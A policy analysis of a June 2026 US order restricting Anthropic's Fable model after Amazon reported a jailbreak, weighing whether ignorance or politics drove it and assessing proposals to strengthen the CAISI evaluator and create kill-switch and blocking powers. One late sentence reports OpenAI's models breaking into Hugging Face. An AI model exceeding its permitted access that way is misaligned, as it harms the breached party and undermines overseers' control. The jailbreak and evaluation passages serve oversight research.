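Critics of the June order often said that the government improvised because it knew too little about Anthropic's models and had no procedure to follow. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, calls the result "vibe policymaking". Bailey, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that the United States cannot reliably measure how dangerous a frontier model is, has not settled how to respond to a dangerous one, and lacks an institution that could do these jobs.

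If officials acted abruptly because they could not tell how dangerous Fable was, better testing should make the next intervention less abrupt. If they knew how dangerous it was and disregarded that knowledge, or acted for other reasons, better testing alone would change little.

### From weak monitoring to a blunt order

The argument that ignorance leads to abrupt intervention has four steps:

1. The government does not monitor frontier models closely as a matter of routine, so it has no settled view of what each one can do.
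2. It therefore tends to learn of a danger when someone outside government raises the alarm.
3. By then people are already using the model, and officials feel they have only hours or days to check the report.
4. The legal powers they can use that quickly were written for other purposes, and officials cannot easily adjust them to the size of the problem.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it enables citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies by giving them access to information and the right to challenge agency decisions in court, and by making it easier for them to act together.

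Patrols are expensive and mostly turn up things that matter little to voters. In his MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik explains that legislators who want to be re-elected prefer alarms because other people pay for the monitoring, while legislators can concentrate on complaints their constituents care about and take credit for dealing with them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was not neglecting oversight, although many scholars believed it was, and that agencies were highly accountable to Congress.

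McCubbins and Schwartz's theory concerns a legislature watching agencies, so it applies only by analogy to agencies watching companies. The analogy partly holds, because Washington had a small patrol in CAISI, which tested models when companies agreed, and Amazon's report led to the order. But McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind a system designed in advance. In June the warning came up on a call about something else, and no published rule specified who should receive such a report, what evidence it should contain or who should check it.

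Alarms also depend on somebody noticing the problem. A company that loses a federal permit knows it and can complain, but outsiders have no comparable way to notice a dangerous ability in a model that only the developer's employees use. A government that relies on alarms may therefore respond quickly to a flaw that several companies report, yet never respond to a worse one that nobody outside the developer has seen.

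The recipient also has to judge whether the alarm is true. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, returned to the subject because some scholars assumed that experts mislead legislators, while others assumed that oversight solves the problem. They modeled when legislators can cope with agencies that know more than they do, and found that under some conditions delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. For AI, much depends on who raises the alarm and whether officials can check it. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the jailbreak it reported, since it was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, but a competitor would have had a reason to.

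Officials left little time for checking, and Anthropic had the letter the day after Amazon's warning. Officials who cannot tell how serious a flaw is have the most reason to fear waiting. A team that routinely tested every leading model could have checked whether older public models gave the same results, the most important comparison for judging severity. Bailey notes that weaker models with the same vulnerability had been public since October 2025. Without a shared measure of risk, he argues, the government cannot distinguish a new danger from an old flaw in a more powerful model. Still, if Anthropic's account of a 90-minute deadline is right, officials chose that deadline, since no outside event is known to have set it.

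Lack of knowledge explains the choice of legal tool least well. Export control law let Commerce act at once, but it governs who may receive an item, so it was poorly suited to a fault in one safeguard. That would have been true even if Commerce had understood Fable perfectly, because it had no law written for the purpose. Two weeks later the White House restricted GPT-5.6 with a request, so milder means were also available, at least for a company willing to cooperate.

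A harsh response may also weaken monitoring before the next alarm. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. One adviser to the large developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Such wariness gives companies a reason to volunteer less information. But a harsh response can also lead to more disclosure, as when Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models as the controls ended.

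### Collingridge and the timing of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that even diligent regulators face. While a technology is new, society can control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

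Frontier models go through this sequence quickly. Before release, delaying a model mainly loses its developer money and makes future users wait, but nobody has seen what the public will do with it. After release, evidence accumulates and more people come to rely on the model. Security teams were already using Fable when Anthropic withdrew it three days after release.

Control of Fable had become costly by then, but Anthropic could still switch the model off within hours because it ran on servers that the company controlled. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot do that, since anyone may have kept a copy. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore much more severe for open-weight models, because a government's last real chance to intervene comes before release.

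Collingridge was also writing about knowledge that nobody has yet. In frontier AI, the developer already has some of the missing knowledge, which a government could obtain early by paying for tests or requiring disclosure, but nobody has the rest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a related distinction, noting that Collingridge stressed the order of events, while Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters stressed uncertainty itself. Fable's safeguards illustrate this uncertainty. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing, yet Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards within two days of release. Earlier government access would have narrowed the gap between what Anthropic and officials knew, but both might still have missed that jailbreak.

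Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people can correct if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling list several ways to do this, including keeping alternatives available, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. By this standard, the order was better in one respect than its critics acknowledged, because Commerce could lift it and did so in stages. But Commerce had published no conditions for lifting the order and no review date, so correcting it depended on negotiation.

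### Overreaction and underreaction

*Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) defines underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has also written extensively about overreaction.

Abrupt intervention can follow a lack of knowledge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks of AI, so it had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts it needed. He said this neglect led it to overreact to predictable safety concerns and to approve models through an "almost vibes-based system." Khan served the other party and has an interest in making this administration look worse than Biden's, but the order of events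 supports his account. The administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI early in 2025, spent the next year keeping federal agencies away from the industry, and then restricted three models in one month.

Khan describes a government that blundered, first by underreacting and then by overreacting. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that scholars are too quick to treat such responses as errors. Politicians may deliberately underreact to avoid blame, or overreact to please voters or signal strong views, and a deliberate underreaction can later lead to a deliberate overreaction. Maor was writing about leaders who are vulnerable to voters, and there is little sign that voters were demanding the withdrawal of Fable. His argument still matters here because a disproportionate response does not by itself show whether the people responsible were badly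 informed.

### How weak evidence produces both errors

A simple calculation shows how far ignorance alone can go. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government must either restrict each new model or let the developer release it. Restricting a harmless model causes a loss of C = 1, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of L = 9, and correct decisions cause no loss. If the probability that a model is dangerous is p, restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C and releasing it has an expected loss of p × L. Restriction has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + L), which is 0.10.

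Suppose also that 5 percent of models are dangerous. A government with no test would release everything, because 0.05 is below the threshold. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. A good test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones would, on average, flag 45 dangerous models and 47.5 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 45/92.5, or about 0.49. The table compares this with two worse tests.

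| | Good test | Weak test | Very weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Best response to an alarm | Restrict | Restrict | Ignore |
| Share of all models restricted | 9.25% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Share of restrictions that are mistaken | 51% | 88% | None made |
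| Dangerous models released, per 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total cost of errors, per 1,000 | 92.5 | 375 | 450 |

With the weak test, the government restricts almost a third of models, and 88 percent of those restrictions are mistaken. Developers would reasonably call this overreaction. With the very weak test, the government ignores every alarm and lets all 50 dangerous models be released, which the victims would call underreaction. In both cases officials are making the best use of the evidence they have, because ignoring the weak test's alarms would raise the cost from 375 to 450, and obeying the very weak test's alarms would raise it from 450 to 510.

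Even the good test leads to slightly more mistaken restrictions than correct ones, because dangerous models are rare in this example and releasing one is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Officials may have been reasonable to restrict Fable even if it was safe enough to stay online, depending on what they knew on 12 June and what they could have found out.

The weak and very weak tests lead to opposite policies, although they differ only in how many dangerous models they catch. If both wrongly flag 30 percent of harmless models, the policy switches at a catch rate of about 63 percent. The government restricts nearly 32 percent of models just above that rate and none just below it. A small change in the evidence, such as one more worrying report, can therefore flip the decision, and companies would see a sudden reversal with no visible cause.

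The example also shows how much time for a second test could be worth. If officials with the weak test ran a second, independent test of the same quality on every flagged model and restricted only those that failed both, they would restrict 11.75 percent of models instead of 32.5 percent. The harm from errors would fall from 375 to 247.5, not counting any harm during the delay, but the number of dangerous models released would rise from 10 to 18. Two tests that tend to make the same errors would help less, so the second should use a different method.

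Real governments have more than two options. They can also limit a model to known users or ask for a fix, and they rarely know how common dangerous models are or how often their tests fail. But the example supports the ignorance argument's central claim that poor evidence can lead even a careful, unbiased government into either error and can make policy unstable.

### Evidence that politics mattered more

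The example assumes that officials act on the best evidence they have. If they had relevant evidence in June and paid it little attention, missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for the abrupt intervention.

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened. It attributes the order to a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials until the following Monday.

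This account relies partly on unnamed sources and conflicts with Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, a task he assigned to CAISI. CAISI may also have had a way to reach the decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. One was the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was also on Politico's list. He may have passed on CAISI's findings, and officials may have considered them and disagreed. The public cannot tell because the findings remain unpublished.

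The administration's treatment of CAISI before the order is better documented. The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's head in April. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to dislike of the company. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. That statement gives no reason for the change, so it does not contradict the other accounts.

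Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. In early May he announced wider testing work with industry. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. That month Commerce removed a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

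The June halt to CAISI's published reviews was meant to last while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable. The report named Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction to halt the reviews. Some people in the administration thought the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

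The order does give the main testing role to bodies other than CAISI. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, pointed out that it assigns the classified benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, as far as possible, keep publishing.

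His letter suggests a more favourable reading of what happened to CAISI. The administration may have wanted expert advice on hacking but preferred to get it from an intelligence agency. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, so moving work there is not the same as rejecting expertise. But the agencies had until August to build the new system, and it did not yet exist in June. The administration had weakened its existing source of advice before the replacement was ready, which contributed to any gaps in its knowledge on 12 June.

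The instability continued after the order. Fall resigned in July after three months, and an official told The Next Web that his appointment was "always intended to be temporary". Axios reported that Arvind Raman, director of the centre's parent agency, NIST, would also be the centre's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

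In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and the science policy director, Michael Kratsios. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the administration's AI decisions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The move might give technical staff more influence over decisions, but it might equally make it harder for them to give unwelcome advice.

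### The Pentagon dispute and similar models

An existing quarrel with Anthropic may also have given the administration a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government designated it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein calls that designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. He reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order in a post as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic "from our building".

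The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Amazon's results were the reason for the order, and weaker public models could reproduce them, officials acting consistently would have asked about those models too. Rozenshtein says that to Anthropic, the order looked like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst.

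The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order but doesn't show that he caused it, and Politico's list of officials included nobody from the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. Bessent, who had received Amazon's warning, later joined Wiles in pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Officials who mainly wanted to punish the company would have had little reason to do that. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. This concern was specific to Anthropic and could explain why they treated its models differently from others with similar abilities.

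OpenAI's experience complicates both explanations. It had better relations with the administration than Anthropic, yet the White House asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 without publishing any criteria. Hostility to one company cannot explain the whole pattern. The lack of a public standard affected both developers, but only Anthropic faced a deadline and threatened penalties. Politics may explain some of that difference, but GPT-5.6 was also not yet public, and OpenAI agreed to limit it.

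### Do weak institutions let politics in?

People who blame the oversight gap can reasonably reply that politics affects decisions most when no trusted institution has established the facts and no procedure limits what officials may do. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how, without clear rules, companies have to deal with personalities and wider politics as much as with policy.

The worked example supports part of the reply by showing that good evidence makes prior beliefs matter less. Suppose one official believes that 5 percent of models are dangerous and another believes that 15 percent are. With the very weak test, the first would release every model and the second would restrict every model, whatever the results. With the good test, both would restrict the models that failed and release the rest.

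A weak test also lets dislike of a company change the decision. Suppose an official counts the cost of wrongly restricting a disfavoured developer's model at half its true value, so that C is 0.5 for that developer. The threshold for restriction then falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. After an alarm from the very weak test, the probability of danger is 0.08, so the official restricts the disfavoured company's model but releases an identical one from a competitor. With the good test, the probability is 0.49 after an alarm, which is above both thresholds, and less than 0.01 after a pass, which is below both. The official would therefore treat the two companies alike despite the bias.

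A good test only helps if officials use it. An official who never reads the result, or is free to ignore it, can do as much harm with a good test as with a bad one. If Transformer's account is correct, officials' failure to use the test was closer to the problem in June, and more testing money for CAISI would not have solved it. A rule requiring Commerce to obtain CAISI's assessment, and to publish a reason for departing from it, would have addressed the problem more directly. It would not stop a determined administration, but it would make ignoring the assessment more embarrassing and easier to challenge.

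The reply also takes weak institutions as given, but politicians decide how strong they are. This administration chose to revoke the Biden order, replace Burns and stop CAISI's publications. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the gutting of agencies, contradictory aims on regulation and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. On this view, political choices produced much of the ignorance, which then gave politics more influence.

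A model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, which Magazinnik also summarises, suggests how this can happen through staffing. Government cannot match private pay, so in their model the officials who invest in expertise are those who care strongly about policy, and only if it gives them influence over decisions. Job security also helps. But political leaders support such expertise only when the experts' views are not too far from their own. Burns's removal fits this prediction if his ties to Anthropic were the reason. The model also implies that, over time, CAISI specialists who could earn several times as much elsewhere will have less reason to stay if they have little say in decisions and their leaders keep changing.

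The best-supported explanation for the June 2026 restrictions combines missing rules with politics. The absence of a standard and a suitable law explains why both Anthropic and OpenAI faced improvised restrictions. Political relations probably account for some of the harsher treatment of Anthropic, though the suspected Chinese access and the timing of the releases may account for much of it. The evidence is weakest for a simple lack of knowledge, since the government had skilled testers who had apparently examined the model. The officials who made the decision may still have known very little of what those testers had found.

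### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The harshness of a decision is a weak test of the ignorance argument, because poor evidence can lead to either overreaction or underreaction. The pattern of mistakes is a better test. If ignorance is the main cause, mistakes should affect favoured and disfavoured companies about equally and become less frequent as testing improves. If politics is the main cause, mistaken restrictions should fall mostly on companies that have quarrelled with the government, dangerous models from friendly companies should escape action, and better testing should make little difference.

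The government had both a quarrel with Anthropic and no agreed way to judge the evidence, so the Anthropic order doesn't show which of them led to the abrupt intervention. A case with only one of these features would be more useful. If an outsider reported a similarly severe jailbreak in a model from a developer on good terms with the White House, and officials again demanded withdrawal within hours, the quarrel with Anthropic would look less important. Conversely, if a future Anthropic model passed the NSA's benchmarks and officials restricted it anyway without giving new evidence, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation.

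Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. UK AISI has more staff than CAISI and tested Fable before its release, but Britain could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model, so the absence of a British order proves little. The European Commission is a better comparison because it has had the power to restrict or withdraw a model since August 2026, has few technical staff for the number of companies it supervises, and works under a law that sets out a procedure. The companies themselves also disclosed the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins in July, so the Commission faced something like an outside alarm. If it gathers and tests evidence before acting on cases like these, that would suggest that a procedure can prevent abrupt decisions even where expertise is scarce. If it acts in haste or lets serious cases drop, that would support the explanation based on missing knowledge.

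Documents from June could settle more than any of these comparisons can. The most useful would be CAISI's evaluation of the model, with the date it was finished and a list of who received it before Lutnick signed the letter. If the evaluation was alarming, Kessler's account becomes more credible and the order looks less arbitrary. If it was reassuring and reached Lutnick in time, that would be strong evidence that something other than missing knowledge drove the decision. If it reached nobody outside CAISI, the people making the decision lacked knowledge that the government already had.

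## The case for stronger public evaluators

Supporters of a stronger CAISI want the government to become good at judging frontier models before it takes on strong powers to restrict them. They expect a government with its own evidence to make fewer mistaken interventions and to choose narrower measures when it does act.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Charlie Bullock is the LawAI researcher who later called the legal basis of the Anthropic letter shaky. The argument rests on four assumptions:

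1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how society can best gain the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
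4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock use the third assumption to argue against leaving AI to the market. They say an unprepared government will still act once it is alarmed, and will be more likely to act harshly or incompetently. They published this in April 2026, two months before the order against Anthropic, which fits their prediction fairly well.

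Winter and Bullock argue that governments should not set strict rules now, because they are bad at predicting technology and find rules hard to undo. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency decide which models count as frontier models and update the definition as the technology changes.

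The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Governments would devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to preparation, and a measure would count as worthwhile even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money would be wasted. That reasoning would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so Congress could not use it to decide whether to spend its next $50 million on testers, secure computers or something else. Skilled evaluators and political attention are also scarcer than money. But someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming can still accept a modest version of the argument, since models that find serious software flaws already exist and CAISI's budget is small.

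One worry is that an agency with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that testing, reporting rules and whistleblower protection give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish a company, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. The events of June 2026 add to their reply, because having a weak evaluator did not protect the industry. CAISI was small and had no power over companies, but the government still found a legal tool for taking two models offline.

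Bailey adds that each improvised intervention sets a precedent that either builds towards a predictable process or makes the next intervention more arbitrary. These precedents matter mainly because they shape expectations, as the next developer will know how the Anthropic and OpenAI cases went. Bailey also expects delay to become more harmful because models increasingly help to write their successors. He would give agencies continuing access to models before release, but no control over the release itself, and would connect CAISI directly to the national security agencies.

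### What the money would buy

IFP estimated the cost of each task that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. A "limited" centre costing $26 million a year could run basic tests on new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or allies. An "equipped" centre costing $84 million could do everything in the plan. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, followed by $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests.

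The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body called CAISI+. Some tests require a model's weights, so the evaluator has to store them and becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo therefore calls for computers with no connection to outside networks, in a facility that could withstand an attack by a foreign state. The cluster could be small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for a similar facility, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on Energy Department computers.

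The table compares these plans with the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill. IFP's staffing and computing figures follow from its cost assumptions.

| | IFP's equipped CAISI | CAISI+ | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $84 million | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | $20 million |
| Staff | About 185 | 80–150 technical staff | No overall number |
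| Secure computing | About $5.7 million a year for all computing | Dedicated high-security facility | No provision |
| Hiring | Existing exceptions to ordinary pay limits | Direct hiring, higher pay scales and retention bonuses | Up to 15 specially paid experts, earning no more than the vice president |
| Legal status | Works under existing law | Director becomes the president's principal adviser on AI risks by statute | Statutory centre within NIST, without regulatory power, for five years |

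Computing looks like the weak point of IFP's plan. Its $5.7 million computing budget has to cover every model CAISI examines in a year, and UK AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do. The problem with CAISI+ is the time it takes to build its secure facility, and the federation expects full capacity only after 18 months or more.

### Where the bills stand

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, six days after the order against Anthropic. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists that vote as the latest action.

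According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit on specially paid experts, then withdrew both. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time.

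The bill's figure is lower than the president's budget request for fiscal 2027, which is $27 million according to IFP and $28 million according to NIST budget slides from June. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately after authorising it. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes science funding for 2027 as still unsettled, with stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. CAISI could therefore get more money even if the bill fails, and passing the bill would not guarantee an increase.

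IFP suggests that if Congress fails to act, Commerce could move money from NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. The 2027 budget request would make that harder by cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is more generous. FedScoop reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported in July that its sponsors had not formally introduced it and that the provision on state laws had almost ended its chances of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

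Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in February, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It would establish CAISI within NIST to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices and to assess models using public information or whatever companies chose to provide. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

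### The first days after an alarm

Suppose a company reports a jailbreak like the one Amazon found, and CAISI has the staff, computers and access that these plans describe. It could respond roughly as follows, though the real timing would depend on the case:

1. Before any alarm, CAISI has tested every leading model with and without safeguards and has agreed with developers how it will get emergency access.
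2. In the first hours, its staff obtain the exact prompts and answers from whoever reported the problem. The director tells the National Security Council that an assessment has begun.
3. During the first day, the staff repeat the attack and record how often it works and how much skill and money it takes.
4. On the second day, they try the same tasks on older models and on open-weight ones. If those succeed too, withdrawing the new model would protect very little.
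5. They also use the technique to request more dangerous help, and compare the answers with those of the version without safeguards. This shows how much of the model's blocked ability the jailbreak unlocks.
6. By about the third day, the director sends decision-makers a written assessment. It explains how confident the staff are and what a fix, tighter access or withdrawal would each achieve.
7. When the developer has a fix, the staff attack that as well, which gives officials a basis for lifting any restriction.

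The public evidence in June never settled how much more of Mythos's ability Amazon's method could unlock. The more dangerous requests on the second day would address that question. Most of the money is spent before an alarm is raised. A few engineers can repeat one attack, but only a permanent programme will already have results for every leading model when an alarm is raised.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting the director, in the most serious cases, put an assessment in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call an emergency meeting of senior national security officials. If attackers were already using the flaw, officials might reasonably restrict the model first and review the decision once the results arrived.

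### Would officials listen?

In June, CAISI had apparently tested the model before the order, but its work seems to have had little influence. Transformer concludes that even a budget as large as UK AISI's might not give CAISI the authority it needs.

Supporters reply that a law can at least give the evaluator a place in policy discussions. The 16 June text of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy and lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The committee later adopted a substitute text, which it described as making technical changes. UK AISI's influence suggests that good connections can matter a great deal.

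A guaranteed seat would help if officials had failed to ask CAISI, but not if they had heard its findings and disregarded them. The Commerce secretary would also appoint the director, and the bill lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation. A director who fears dismissal could withhold it. A duty to publish at least a summary after the government restricts a model would make that harder.

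The bill could also make CAISI's evidence harder to use. When a company gives the centre information, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This encourages companies to be open, but if CAISI confirmed a serious flaw with a developer's help, Commerce might have to justify a restriction with other evidence. The text does not make clear whether the ban covers the centre's own test results.

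### Competing with company pay

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal workers, and that senior researchers earn five times as much or more. No bill before Congress would close that gap. The 15 specially paid posts in the House bill would cover less than a fifth of the technical staff in even the smallest version of CAISI+.

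But an evaluator can recruit good people without matching company pay. The federation notes that many top industry researchers have sought university posts at far lower salaries to get more freedom in their research. UK AISI and CAISI have both hired capable researchers despite the pay gap. Freedom to publish helps attract such researchers, so the administration's decision in June to stop CAISI's published assessments probably hurt recruitment as well as public knowledge.

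Government can also hire experts without making them civil servants. The federation proposes a national AI laboratory that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could set salaries outside federal limits. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to establish, and the Energy Department has drawn complaints that it micromanages its own centres. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The corps would be quicker to use, but its members might have to judge their own employer or a competitor.

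### The risk of capture

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Staff who came from AI companies, or hope to join one, may share the industry's assumptions. Some funding ideas would add to these conflicts of interest. IFP supports the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation so that companies and charities could pay for some of CAISI's work. Anthropic has promised computing power for government tests. Under the House bill, the director would have to consult AI developers before publishing standards and would need a company's consent to publish information it had supplied.

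UK AISI's dependence on companies has not stopped it from finding flaws, but companies choose which of its findings to include in their own reports, so the public cannot tell whether they left out more embarrassing ones. This dependence may be a greater risk to what an evaluator publishes than to what it tells the government privately.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review CAISI+ after three years, along with a National Academies study of its technical work. Congress could also pay for CAISI+'s computing. Neither change would stop a company from refusing access. The federation asks the White House to study whether CAISI+ needs a legal right to test models or demand documents. Such a right would most directly reduce CAISI+'s dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation, and it would not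 have to include the power to block a release.

### Where CAISI should sit

NIST has experience in measurement and standards. It does not regulate companies, so they can share unflattering results with less fear of punishment. But CAISI's director ranks several levels below the officials who made the June decisions. The federation also cites reports that NIST's buildings are "crumbling".

The draft Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would also license private auditors. A separate agency could have more direct access to the commerce secretary and work more closely with BIS on export controls. That might produce better-informed orders, but companies might disclose less if their test results went straight to the office that could restrict them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the secretary study a move within the department without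 requiring one.

According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy is the strongest candidate because it has national security expertise and supercomputers. The Pentagon is a major customer for AI, and its dispute with Anthropic might make the industry doubt its neutrality. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, but diplomacy is a small part of testing models.

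For now, CAISI should probably stay in NIST, with a guaranteed line to the National Security Council and an agreement to use the Department of Energy's secure computers. These arrangements would give it much of what it could gain by moving, without reorganising a small team that had no permanent leader in November. The case for moving it would be stronger if Congress gave CAISI powers to compel companies, because NIST's voluntary role would then be less of an advantage.

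## The case for a legal power to block unsafe models

A better-funded CAISI could warn officials that a model was dangerous, but it could not keep the model off the market. Officials who believed the warning would have to persuade the developer or find another law to use, as they did in June 2026. Supporters of a statutory blocking power want Congress to decide in advance when the government may stop a model, what it has to prove and who can overrule it.

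### Why the government may block models anyway

The case rests on a prediction that a government will stop a model it considers dangerous enough, whether or not Congress has passed a law allowing it to. The June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. It notes that experts across the political spectrum agree.

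After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restriction, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

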